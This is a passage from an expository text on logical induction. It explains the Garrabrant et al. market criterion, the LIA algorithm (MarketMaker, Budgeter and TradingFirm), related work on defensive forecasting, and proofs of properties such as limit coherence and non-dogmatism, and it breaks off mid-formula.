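Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process lists "1+1=2" on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are still worthless in at least one plausible world. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader is $5 ahead on day 10, $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

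A trader can also exploit a market without buying shares in any statement that PA proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. The trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents and 10 shares in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all.

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | $0 | −$5 |
| Only φ is true | $10 | $5 |
| Only ψ is true | $10 | $5 |
| Both are true | $20 | $15 |

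Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the world in the top row is no longer plausible, and shares that cost $5 are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely. In the simplest case, φ is "PA is consistent" and ψ is its negation. The shares are then worth exactly $10 from the start, because exactly one of the two statements is true in every plausible world.

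### What Hacking and Eells had asked for

In the classical Dutch book argument, a bookmaker who has worked out one digit of π that the reasoner hasn't can take her money. Hacking's remedy in 1967 was to require that the bookmaker know no more than the reasoner. Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that Hacking applied the laws of probability only to logical facts that the person knows, and used a narrow sense of "know". In this sense, someone may know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because he has never put the two together.

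Eells thought Hacking's standard was too lenient. The person in the earlier example, who priced "the digit is a 7" at 60 cents and "the digit is odd" at 50, counts as rational if she hasn't noticed that these prices conflict, because no bookmaker whom Hacking allows has noticed it either. The standard requires only that she not be aware of her own incoherence, so the less she notices, the easier it is to meet.

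Garber's 1983 proposal had both this problem and the opposite one. It requires a reasoner to be logically omniscient within a limited language, such as one with only "and", "or" and "not", and leaves her free outside it. She must be certain of every logical truth in that language, including ones thousands of symbols long, but may doubt "for every x, if x is F then x is F". Eells concluded that whether a rational person has to recognise a fact should depend on how complex it is. Rationality might even come in degrees, according to how much complexity a person can handle. Eells left others to develop such a measure.

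Garrabrant and colleagues say their approach is close in spirit to Hacking's, though they find his methods unsatisfactory. They were also inspired by Aaronson's 2013 argument that computational complexity must play a part in any answer. Their criterion limits how much computation the bookmaker may use to find his bets. This limit doesn't depend on what the reasoner has noticed, so she can't meet the criterion by being inattentive.

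This is only partly what Eells wanted, because the criterion doesn't sort individual facts by their complexity. Any single fact, however hard to discover, fits into a short program, so some trader has the 10^100th digit of π written into it and buys one share in the correct value each day, starting on the first day at 10 cents a share. If the price stays at 10 cents for a thousand days and then rises to $1, this trader makes $900. The criterion allows that, but it doesn't allow the price to stay at 10 cents forever. A logical inductor therefore has to recognise every theorem eventually, but has no deadline for any particular one. Computing time makes a difference only for infinite lists of statements, since a trader can't have infinitely many answers written into it.

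### Changing the parts of the definition

The choice of polynomial time is the least important part of the criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, says this choice is "not crucial to the definition". Polynomial-time programs are convenient mainly because combining them gives more polynomial-time programs. If traders had only n² steps on day n, a logical inductor would have to learn fewer patterns and could run faster.

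Giving traders more time changes surprisingly little. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors over Other Complexity Classes* shows that every ordinary logical inductor contains one that withstands exponential-time traders. The second inductor uses only the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth day being 2^(2^n). Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit this thinned-out market. An ordinary trader could then copy its moves in the original market, trading only on those days. The exponential trader makes only its fourth move on day 65,536, and the days grow so fast that its moves eventually fit within polynomial time. The ordinary trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

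Some limit on the traders' running time is necessary, though. Suppose traders could use any program that always finishes. Let R(n) be a version of the program R that computes the market's price on day n for "R(n) prints 1" and prints 1 only if that price is below 50 cents. A trader with unlimited time can run R(n) before it bets, and it gains at least 50 cents on every share. It keeps its possible losses small by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. Every computable market would therefore be exploitable, so the reasoner has to have more time than the traders she faces. *Logical Predictors Cannot Dominate Their Own Complexity Class* similarly shows that, in forecasting, no predictor with a given time limit can be sure of doing as well, up to a constant factor, as every other predictor with the same limit.

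The bound on losses keeps the definition from counting a gambler with unlimited losses as exploiting the market. Suppose half the statements on some list are true, nobody can find a pattern in them, and the market prices each at 50 cents, which is the best it can do. A gambler can stake $1 on the first statement and double the stake after every loss. Each win recovers all the losses since the last win and leaves $1 over, so his winnings keep growing. But ten losses in a row cost him $1,023, twenty cost over $1 million, and losing runs of every length eventually occur. If the definition ignored losses, this gambler would exploit even the best possible prices. The bound can be any size, so a trader may lose $1 million first and still count as exploiting the market.

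The criterion values a trader's shares in every plausible world because simpler ways of valuing them don't work. If shares were valued at the market's own prices, the trader that buys "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day would never show a profit while the price stayed there, so a market would be safest if it never changed its prices. If only money paid out counted, the trader with 10 shares each in φ and ψ would never collect anything, because the deductive process never lists either statement. The prices of unprovable statements could then be arbitrarily incoherent. If only the worlds that agree with all of PA counted, no program could calculate how much a trader stands to lose, and the algorithm that meets the criterion depends on that calculation.

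The definition also requires a trader's losses to stay bounded in all of these worlds, while at any given time its gains need to be large in only one. Suppose the price of a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted is 1 cent on the first day, half a cent on the second, a quarter of a cent on the third, and so on. A trader that buys one share a day never spends more than 2 cents. After 1,000 days its shares are worth $1,000 in any world where the statement is true, and no theorem will ever rule out all of those worlds. This trader exploits the market, although nobody can ever show that it made a profit. If exploitation required a gain in every plausible world, a market could treat an open possibility as impossible without being exploited.

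The reasoner does not have to be logically omniscient, mainly because a trader must make unlimited gains to exploit the market. If any guaranteed profit counted as exploitation, the market would have to price every theorem at $1 from the start. This is because, for every theorem, there is a trader that buys one share in it on the first day and then stops, and this trader profits unless the price is already $1. A time limit on traders would not help, since such a trader needs hardly any time to run.

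The drawback of this leniency is that the criterion places no constraint on any finite number of days. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor. Suppose some trader exploited the altered market. A second trader, with the nonsense prices written into its program, could make exactly the same trades in the original market and would pay different prices only during those million days. The difference in cash is a fixed, finite amount, so the second trader would also have bounded losses and unlimited gains, and the original market would not have been a logical inductor.

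### Turning failures into opponents

The fast programs that pick statements from a list in the Benford test were already something like opponents. Programs in the market also place bets, so they can profit from many other kinds of mistake.

This suggests a general way to replace a list of requirements. For each requirement, a researcher describes an opponent who gains from a method that violates it. The researcher then finds a class of opponents that includes all of these and requires that no opponent in the class win. The resulting criterion implies every requirement translated this way, and others that nobody had thought to list. Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed logical inductors to meet only two of the seventeen requirements, computable approximability and approximate inexploitability, and that ten more follow.

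Opponents can also be much simpler than rival forecasters. In the Solomonoff-style attempt at the Benford test, every program had to supply its own answers. A trader is given the market's current prices and only has to find a flaw in them. One trader might check only whether φ and "not not φ" have the same price, and another might use only the fact that a certain program never prints anything above 2. Each trader contributes one small piece of logical knowledge, and the market has to take account of them all. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the framework works so well.

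A requirement can be translated into the criterion only if violating it lets a trader keep gaining without risking ever larger losses. Violating Gaifman inductivity doesn't allow this. Suppose a market settles at 90 cents for "PA is consistent", which is true but unprovable. A trader who buys a share every day gains 10 cents on each one in worlds where PA is consistent, but loses 90 cents in worlds where it isn't, and the deductive process never rules those out. After 1,000 days the trader is either $100 ahead or $900 behind. Its possible losses grow forever, so it doesn't exploit the market. If the criterion did count this as exploitation, no computable market that is coherent in the limit could satisfy it.

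Efficiency can't be translated either, because traders respond only to prices, and a fast program and a slow one can produce the same prices.

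## Step five: constructing an algorithm that meets the criterion

The criterion might have been so strict that nothing could meet it. The statement that every logical inductor is coherent in the limit would then be true but would describe nothing. This was a real risk, because researchers on this problem had already found reasonable requirements that could not be met together. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to prove that, for every deductive process, some market satisfies the criterion. Their proof gives an explicit algorithm, which also meets the requirement that a program can produce the probabilities.

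The reasoner has much more time to compute than the traders. On day n she can run a trader's program and read the formula it produces before she announces any prices. But the formula gives only the amount the trader will buy or sell at each possible price, so she can't tell what the trader will do until she has chosen the prices. This is circular, because she needs to know what the traders will do in order to choose safe prices.

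### A trader that leaves no stable price

Suppose a trader buys one share in a statement if today's price is below 50 cents, and sells one share otherwise. At 40 cents it buys, gaining 60 cents if the statement is true, and at 50 cents it sells, gaining 50 cents if the statement is false. The trader makes a trade at every price, and one of the two outcomes always earns it at least 50 cents.

The reasoner could tolerate this with an ordinary statement, since the other outcome costs the trader money. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a statement χ for which she can't: "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If she sets the price below 50 cents, the trader buys χ, and χ is true. If she sets it at 50 cents or more, the trader sells χ, and χ is false. The trader wins at least 50 cents either way, and it can do the same with a new χ on later days. If the definition of a trader allowed this strategy,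 no computable market would meet the criterion.

Garrabrant told his colleagues at MIRI about the gamblers on the day he thought of them. Jessica Taylor first pointed out that allowing only continuous strategies, in which a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the trade, would avoid the problem. The same day, she and Garrabrant proved that a market can withstand every gambler who uses a continuous strategy.

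A continuous trader can't jump from buying to selling. It can buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one at any price from 51 cents, and in between buy

100 × (0.50 − price)

shares. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing. χ is then false, but the trader has no money on it. The trader can make the change steeper, say between 49.99 and 50.01 cents, but on the way from buying to selling it still has to pass through zero. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the condition as a limit on precision. The trader sees the prices, but cannot respond to arbitrarily small differences between them.

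Taylor's suggestion came from earlier work on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M print 1 with probability greater than p?", even when M itself consults the device. A program could query the oracle about whether it prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such oracles exist using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is related to the theorem that logical induction uses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*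 (2025) gives a simplified version of the proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention other conditions that could replace continuity. One closely resembles the oracle's solution. At exactly 50 cents, the trader with the jump at that price could accept any trade between selling one share and buying one. That range includes not trading, so 50 cents is a stable price. Another option is to show traders only random samples instead of prices, with a statement priced at 70 cents coming up true 70% of the time.

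The restricted gamblers still had to be able to exploit bad markets. Garrabrant and Taylor checked, again on the first day, that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both limit coherence and the Benford test. For example, a continuous version of the gambler who profits from a price that swings between 40 and 60 cents starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents, holds a whole share if the price reaches 40, starts selling above 55, and has sold everything by 60. It earns at least 10 cents on each swing instead of 20, and because it never holds more than one share, it is never more than 45 cents down. Its total gains still have no upper limit if the price keeps swinging.

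### Setting prices against a single trader

The algorithm has three parts. One of them, MarketMaker, sets the prices and deals with only one trader. It takes that trader's formula for the day and looks for prices at which the trader can gain little or nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The proof that such prices exist uses a rule for adjusting them. Take any price p, add the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

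new price = max(0, min(1, p + demand at p)).

Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it an "odd property", but it works because the trader can't gain at any price that the rule leaves unchanged. If the trader does nothing at such a price, it gains nothing. If it buys, the price must already be $1, since the rule would otherwise have raised it, and the trader can't profit by paying $1 for a ticket that pays at most $1. If it sells, the price must already be $0, so the trader is giving tickets away and can't profit.

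Suppose the trader's demand is 2(0.6 − p). For any p above 0.2, the rule replaces p with p + 2(0.6 − p), which is 1.2 − p. The only price this leaves unchanged is 0.60, where demand is zero and the market clears. Applying the rule repeatedly would not find that price, though. Starting from 0.50, the price would alternate between 0.70 and 0.50. The rule is used only to prove that a suitable price exists.

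For one statement, a graph shows why such a price exists. If the old price runs along the bottom of a square and the new price up the side, the graph of the rule is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal where the new price equals the old one. A trader whose trades jump as the price changes breaks the line, which can then pass the diagonal without touching it.

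With several statements, the prices have to be found together, because the demand for one statement may depend on the price of another. The possible price lists for k statements form a k-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The adjustment rule is a map of this kind as long as the trader's formulas are continuous, which is why the definition of a trader requires continuity.

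One example is the trader that compares φ with "not not φ". If their prices are p and q, it buys q − p shares in φ and p − q shares in "not not φ". The rule then swaps the two prices, so it leaves them unchanged exactly when they are equal, whether both are 20 cents or both are 90. This trader forces the market to give the two statements the same price, but other traders determine what that price is.

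Garrabrant and colleagues call this result the fixed point lemma. It guarantees that exact prices exist, but they may not be fractions. For example, if demand is 0.5 − p², the market clears at the square root of one half, which is not a fraction. MarketMaker therefore allows a small loss. On day n it goes through finite lists of fractional prices, one after another, and stops at the first list on which the trader's gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such a list exists because fractional prices close enough to the exact ones keep the gain within that limit. Checking a list takes finitely many steps, because only the truth values of the statements being traded matter.

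Take demand 2(0.6 − p) again, and suppose that MarketMaker tries 0 and 1 first, then halves, thirds, quarters and fifths.

| Price tried | Trader's response | Most it can gain | Days on which the price passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 1.2 shares | $1.20 | none |
| 1 | sells 0.8 of a share | $0.80 | none |
| 1/2 | buys 0.2 of a share | $0.10 | 1 to 3 |
| 1/3 | buys 0.53 of a share | $0.36 | 1 |
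| 2/3 | sells 0.13 of a share | $0.09 | 1 to 3 |
| 3/5 | does nothing | nothing | all |

The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 on day 2, 12.5 on day 3 and 6.25 on day 4. So MarketMaker sets the price at 1/2 for the first three days and at 3/5 from day 4 on. A different order of fractions would give different prices on the early days.

The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never reaches 1. Whatever the trader does, its total gain stays below $1 in every world, so it does not exploit the market.

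This holds even in worlds that contradict the theorems listed so far, because MarketMaker doesn't use logic. It doesn't take the deductive process as input or use the meanings of the statements. It prices only the statements that its trader buys or sells.

### Keeping each trader within a budget

The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many of them. The algorithm can add their trades together and have MarketMaker treat the total as a single trader, but it must limit each trader's losses first. Otherwise, one trader could gain $1 every day while another loses $1 every day. The total would gain nothing, which is all that MarketMaker guarantees, but the first trader would still exploit the market.

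Budgeter does this. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it works out for each plausible world how much money the trader would have left in that world, and how much today's trade would lose there. It then shrinks the whole trade by the same factor, just enough that the trader can cover the loss in every plausible world:

factor = the smallest value of (money left ÷ today's loss) over the plausible worlds, or 1 if that is smaller.

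Suppose a trader with $1 tries to buy 4 shares of a statement at 50 cents each. If the statement is false, the trade loses $2. The trader has only $1, so the trade is scaled by a factor of 1/2, to 2 shares. If the deductive process has already listed the statement as a theorem, the statement is true in every plausible world and the purchase can't lose money. The trader can then buy all 4 shares, and the $1 budget wouldn't limit a larger purchase either.

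Budgeter calculates past losses from the original trader's uncut trades. Once the original has been down b dollars in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter permanently stops the budgeted version from trading. In the example, the original spends $2 on its 4 shares and is down $2 if the statement is false. The $1 version therefore keeps its 2 shares but never trades again, even if the statement turns out to be true. With a budget of $3, Budgeter does not change the same trade. More generally, a trader whose losses always stay below b dollars trades exactly as before.

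The size of today's loss depends on today's prices, which are not yet set, so the factor must also be a formula in those prices. The definition allows only a restricted form of division, so Budgeter divides only by quantities that are at least 1 or already known to be positive. This keeps the shrunken trade a continuous function of the prices, which MarketMaker can still process.

Budgeter is also the only part of the algorithm that uses logic. It needs the list of theorems to decide which worlds are plausible, and it applies the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It treats a statement that begins with "for every" as a single unit, so a number could stand in for the statement. Garrabrant and colleagues write out the theorem prover's input to the algorithm as a series of messages like "#92305 or #19666 is true". The algorithm learns about arithmetic through the effect of these messages on which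 traders can keep trading.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm, the remaining part, merges all the traders into one. It needs a list that includes every trader whose program runs in polynomial time, but no program can always determine whether another runs in polynomial time. The standard solution is to pair every program with every polynomial and use the polynomial as a time limit. A program paired with n³ + 5 gets n³ + 5 steps on day n, and if it hasn't produced a valid formula by then, it makes no trade that day. The list then contains only polynomial-time traders, and it includes all of them because each is paired with some polynomial that gives it enough steps.

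TradingFirm also needs a budget for each trader, but nobody can know in advance how much a trader has to risk before it starts to win. The firm therefore runs a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget at once. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and the firm multiplies that copy's trades by this weight. The copies of trader 1 have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The weights for trader 2 add up to 1/4, those for trader 3 add up to 1/8, and the weights for all traders add up to 1.

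A program can write this sum out each day, even though it has infinitely many terms. Trader k doesn't start until day k, so only n traders are active on day n. From their formulas, the program can compute an upper limit on what any of them could have lost by then. Copies of a trader with budgets above that limit are identical, so TradingFirm can replace them with a single copy that has their combined weight.

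Suppose the only active traders are trader 1, with a demand of 0.9 − p for some statement, and trader 2, with a demand of 0.3 − p, and that neither is short of money. The market clears when

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.70. At that price, trader 1 buys 0.2 of a share and trader 2 sells 0.4. After weighting, each amount is 0.1 of a share, so in effect they trade with each other. The price is an average of 90 and 30 cents in which the first trader counts twice as much as the second.

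Now suppose the statement is a theorem and is already on the list. Trader 1 can't lose by buying it. Trader 2 loses 12 cents a day, so its copy with a $1 budget runs out of money and stops after about nine days. Trader 2's weight then falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the clearing price rises to 78 cents. The price rises to about 83 cents after the $2 copy stops and about 86 cents after the $3 copy stops. It keeps moving towards 90 cents as more of trader 2's copies stop. Raising the price to $1 would require a trader that keeps buying at any price below $1, and the full list contains plenty of those.

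### Why no trader can exploit the result

The complete algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA, repeats two steps every day. TradingFirm uses the past prices to produce one large formula for the day's trades. MarketMaker then finds prices at which those trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and those prices are the reasoner's probabilities for the day.

The proof that LIA meets the criterion is short. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

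1. The trader is on TradingFirm's list, say as number k. Starting on day k instead of day 1 changes its total by a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market.
2. Its possible losses have a limit, so they always stay below some whole number of dollars b. The copy with budget b therefore makes exactly the same trades, and its possible gains have no limit either.
3. The other copies can't cancel those gains. A copy with budget b′ never loses more than b′ dollars, and after weighting, the losses of all the copies together come to at most $2.
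4. So the firm's worth is always at least 2^(−k−b) times the worth of the successful copy, minus $2. Since the copy's possible worth has no upper limit, neither does the firm's.
5. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's gains below $1 in every world, which is a contradiction.

TradingFirm is far too slow to count as an efficiently computable trader, since it needs LIA's own past prices, which take a long time to compute. The argument still holds, because MarketMaker can prevent any single trader from exploiting the market if it is given that trader's formulas, however long they took to produce.

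The same inequality limits how much each trader can make. Since the firm's worth is below $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, the gains of trader k with budget b stay below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304, which is finite, as the criterion requires, but only weakly constrains the market's mistakes. For a trader far down the list, the limit is too large to be useful in practice.

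### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA. The running time depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries fractions, and their definitions leave both orders open. They chose definitions that make the proofs clear, and they say the algorithm has "abysmal runtime".

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose the firm trades in only 20 statements on day 20. There are about a million ways to label 20 statements true or false, and MarketMaker may have to check each price list against all of them. Even with only whole-cent prices, there would be about 10^40 lists, and whole cents may well be too coarse because the limit on the firm's gains that day is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Budgeter makes the problem worse because its formula for a trade includes the trade's possible loss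 in each plausible world, so the formulas grow as fast as the number of worlds.

The list of traders also causes delay. If TradingFirm goes through programs in order of length, a trader whose program is 100 bits long comes after about 10^30 shorter ones and can't make its first trade until about day 10^30. Until then, the market may keep making a mistake that only this trader would correct.

The algorithm runs on small cases. A later Python version, written to explain the theory to software engineers, leaves out the list of all programs because including it would make testing hopeless. Instead, the user supplies one new trader with each new fact and can put the interesting traders first. In one demonstration, the only trader demanded 8 − 10p shares of "Socrates is a man" at price p, buying or selling at most one share, and the search returned a price of exactly 4/5. This confirms that the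 parts work together, but it doesn't test how well the method would do on mathematics.

For a practical version, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest taking a limited subject, using only very fast traders, and replacing the search with gradient descent, the method of repeated small improvements used to train neural networks. As of 2016, nobody had tested whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns.

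The other weakness, which a faster search would not remove, is that nobody can say in general how long to wait for a good answer. Limit coherence already rules out a computable guarantee for all statements, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors can't have one even for theorems alone. Suppose a program could name, for each statement and each margin, a day after which the statement's probability stays within that margin of 1, provided that it is a theorem. Anyone could then test whether a statement is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day after the named one on which the probability is still too low. If the statement is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because a logical inductor is non-dogmatic and the probability therefore settles somewhere below 1. One of the searches would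 always finish, but no such test for theorems exists for a theory as strong as PA.

This applies to every logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the trade-off between computing time per day and the number of days needed, as a possible source of further problems.

### Old tools and new ones

Much of the construction was standard. Brouwer's theorem is a basic result of topology. Computer scientists routinely list the polynomial-time programs by giving each one a time limit. Solomonoff's predictor had already combined an infinite list of programs by giving them shrinking weights.

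MarketMaker's way of setting prices was not new either, although Garrabrant and Taylor came to it through reflective oracles and the 2016 paper cites none of the earlier work. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game in which a forecaster announces the probability of an event each round and a sceptic bets against it. Before each forecast, the sceptic has to reveal his strategy for the round as a continuous function of the forecast. The forecaster can then keep the sceptic's money from ever increasing by picking a probability at which he bets nothing or, if there isn't one, by picking 1 if he buys at every probability and 0 if he sells at every probability. This is the fixed point lemma for a single price.

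Vovk and colleagues also dealt with the equivalent of χ, a sequence constructed by the statistician Philip Dawid in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so that every forecast is badly wrong. Their forecasts for this sequence approach 0.5, and neither a continuous test nor an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision can detect the error. Logical inductors treat statements like χ the same way. Vovk and colleagues conjectured that every natural law of classical probability has a corresponding continuous betting strategy, which would explain why Garrabrant and Taylor lost so little by excluding discontinuous ones.

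*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, also from 2005, extends the theorem to forecasts with any number of dimensions, and so to many prices. If the possible outcomes are all the ways of labelling k statements true or false, the forecasts fill the same k-dimensional cube that MarketMaker searches, and again some forecast leaves the sceptic unable to gain whatever happens. *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects the idea to an older lemma by Leonid Levin, under which any test of randomness has forecasts that are ideal by that test's standard. Researchers still use these methods, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) is a tutorial on them.

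A single price can be found quickly. Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving the range of possible values ten times, which locates it to within about a thousandth. They ran their program on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. The forecasts followed both changes, though they slowed near 0.5 on the way back up. Halving a range doesn't work when many prices must be found together, so LIA has to search for them by brute force.

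Logical induction had to handle bets that stay open, which the earlier work did not. In the forecasting game, the outcome arrives at the end of each round, so the sceptic's wealth is always a definite number. But a share in an unproved statement may stay open for any length of time before a proof appears, and a share in an independent statement never pays out. In the meantime, its owner's wealth differs from one plausible world to another. The algorithm therefore values the traders in every plausible world, and Budgeter enforces their limits there. This connects the betting game to a growing list of theorems. Defensive forecasting had no counterpart to this step, and without it MarketMaker's prices would have nothing to do with mathematics.

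## Step six: checking the criterion against the list

LIA meets the logical induction criterion, but the criterion is only about traders and money. Garrabrant and colleagues still had to show that a market no fast trader can exploit has the properties on their list. In nearly all their proofs, they assume that a logical inductor lacks some property, then describe a trader that could use this failure to make unlimited gains with limited losses. The criterion rules out such a trader, so the inductor must have the property.

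The criterion covers every trader that is a fast program, so a suitable trader only has to exist, even if nobody can find it. Any number the trader uses can be written into its program. The traders described below switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the definition doesn't allow, but each has a continuous version that exploits the same mistake.

### Prices settle, and settle coherently

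With a small change, the argument about the gambler who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 proves that every price settles. If a statement's price never settled, there would be a price p and a margin ε such that the statement traded below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader programmed with p and ε could repeatedly buy one share below p − ε and sell it above p + ε. It wouldn't have to predict when the next swing would come, and it could wait a century for one without losing money. The criterion rules out the unlimited profit this would bring, so every price must approach a limit, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as P∞(φ).

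To show that these limits are coherent, "Logical Induction" uses a result of Gaifman's that reduces coherence to three conditions. Theorems must get 1, refutable statements must get 0, and if φ and ψ can't both be true, P∞(φ or ψ) must equal P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). Traders like those in the earlier examples enforce all three. One keeps buying a listed theorem priced below $1, another keeps selling a refuted statement priced above $0, and a third trades φ and ψ against "φ or ψ".

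Demski's 2012 algorithm was already coherent in the limit. The criterion goes beyond it mainly in what it requires before any proof arrives.

### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

If a program can write out a list of theorems in polynomial time, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

Suppose that on infinitely many days n, the nth theorem cost less than 95 cents. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share of that day's theorem, and hold it until the deductive process proved the theorem. It would gain at least 5 cents, and could then do the same with the next underpriced theorem. It would never have more than 95 cents invested at once, but its gains would grow without limit.

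This trader may profit very slowly. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 2ⁿ, and the trader makes its first purchase on day 20. It gets its 5 cents on day 1,048,576. It then buys a theorem numbered above a million, whose proof appears after day 2^1,000,000. The argument still works because the definition of exploitation ignores how long the gains take. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and note that a cleverer trader could profit from the same mistake faster.

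The theorem applies even to programs whose behaviour nobody can prove in general. Suppose a slow program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove that it always does. Running prg on any n yields a PA proof of that case, so "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem for every n. Each of these statements is also quick to write down, so a logical inductor comes to believe the nth one by day n, however long prg takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. In their version of the story, Hardy checks enough formulas to start trusting the later ones, whose proofs are beyond him.

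The inductor also has to make the prices of "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2" add up to about $1 by day n. If they kept adding up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out $1 on the winner, and keep 5 cents. Similar trades enforce every linear relation between truth values that a fast program can list. For example, if an error in some other program always means that prg outputs 0, the price of "prg(n)=0" must be at least about as high as the price of the claim that the error occurs. These relations limit which combinations of prices are possible, and the limits tighten as more relations are added, but they don't reveal the value of prg(n).

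If an inductor is going to reach some probability for the statements on a list, it learns to reach it without delay. For example, if the price of the nth statement always reaches 30 cents on some day after day n, then for large n the price must already be close to 30 cents or higher on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy early and sell at the later price.

### Statements that look random

A list that mixes true and false statements needs a different trader, because nobody can be sure of gaining on any single share. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run frequency of true statements is p in every infinite part of the list that a certain kind of rule can pick out. The Benford test had a similar condition, with fast programs as the rules. Here the rules may also use the market's prices, and the proof depends on this.

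If claims that the digit of π at some enormous position is a 7 are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, the market's price for the nth claim on day n must approach 10 cents. If the market priced these claims above 15 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell them one at a time, as the gambler did with overpriced Benford statements. The trader would pick claims priced above 15 cents after its last bet was settled. This is a rule of the permitted kind, so about 10% of the claims it picks are true, and it gains at least 5 cents a share on average. The same argument applies to prices that are too low.

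Calibration is harder to guarantee. A list might begin with the statement that a certain far digit of π is even. The next ten statements are all equivalent to the claim that another such digit is even, the next hundred concern a third digit, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every statement 50%. But the tenth group has a billion members. If its digit is even, at least 90% of the statements up to the end of that group are true, so she looks badly calibrated even though her probabilities were right. If a later digit is odd, at most 10% will be true by the end of its group, and she will look just as badly calibrated.

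The guarantee for such lists is therefore weak. The average gap between prices and truth keeps coming back to 0, but it may move away in between. It converges to 0 if the frequency of true statements settles, or if a fast program can find out how each statement turned out before the inductor prices the next one that counts. The guarantee for the prices themselves is stronger. A stronger version of the theorem about pseudorandom lists considers only rules that limit the weight they put on new statements until earlier ones are settled, so a whole group counts for little more than one statement. If the digits are hard to predict, the inductor's prices on the grouped list approach 50 cents.

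### Why no open question is ever closed

The trader used to prove non-dogmatism may never collect any money. Suppose the axioms can't refute a statement φ, but its price falls towards 0. The trader starts with $1 and buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, a second below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time.

| Purchase | Price must be below | Most it can have spent | Shares held |
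|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50¢ | 50¢ | 1 |
| 2nd | 25¢ | 75¢ | 2 |
| 3rd | 12.5¢ | 87.5¢ | 3 |
| 10th | about 0.1¢ | 99.9¢ | 10 |
| 20th | about 0.0001¢ | 99.9999¢ | 20 |

The trader never spends the whole dollar, but if the price goes to 0, the number of shares grows without limit. The deductive process never rules out every world in which φ is true, and in those worlds the shares are worth $1 each. The trader would then exploit the market, so the limit price of φ must be above 0. The price of a statement that the axioms can't prove must have a limit below $1, by the same argument applied to "not φ".

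This guarantee applies only in the limit. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule against unfounded certainty after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Logical inductors can break Cromwell's rule on any particular day, for example by pricing an unproved claim at exactly $1, but they can't keep doing so forever.

A small change to the argument gives uniform non-dogmatism. For any consistent theory whose axioms a program can write out, let φₙ be the claim that the first n axioms are all true. If the limit prices of these claims had no positive lower bound, the trader could always find one cheap enough for its next purchase, and every share it bought would pay out in a world where the whole theory is true. The theory therefore keeps some positive probability.

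Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on how complex a statement is. If the axioms don't refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

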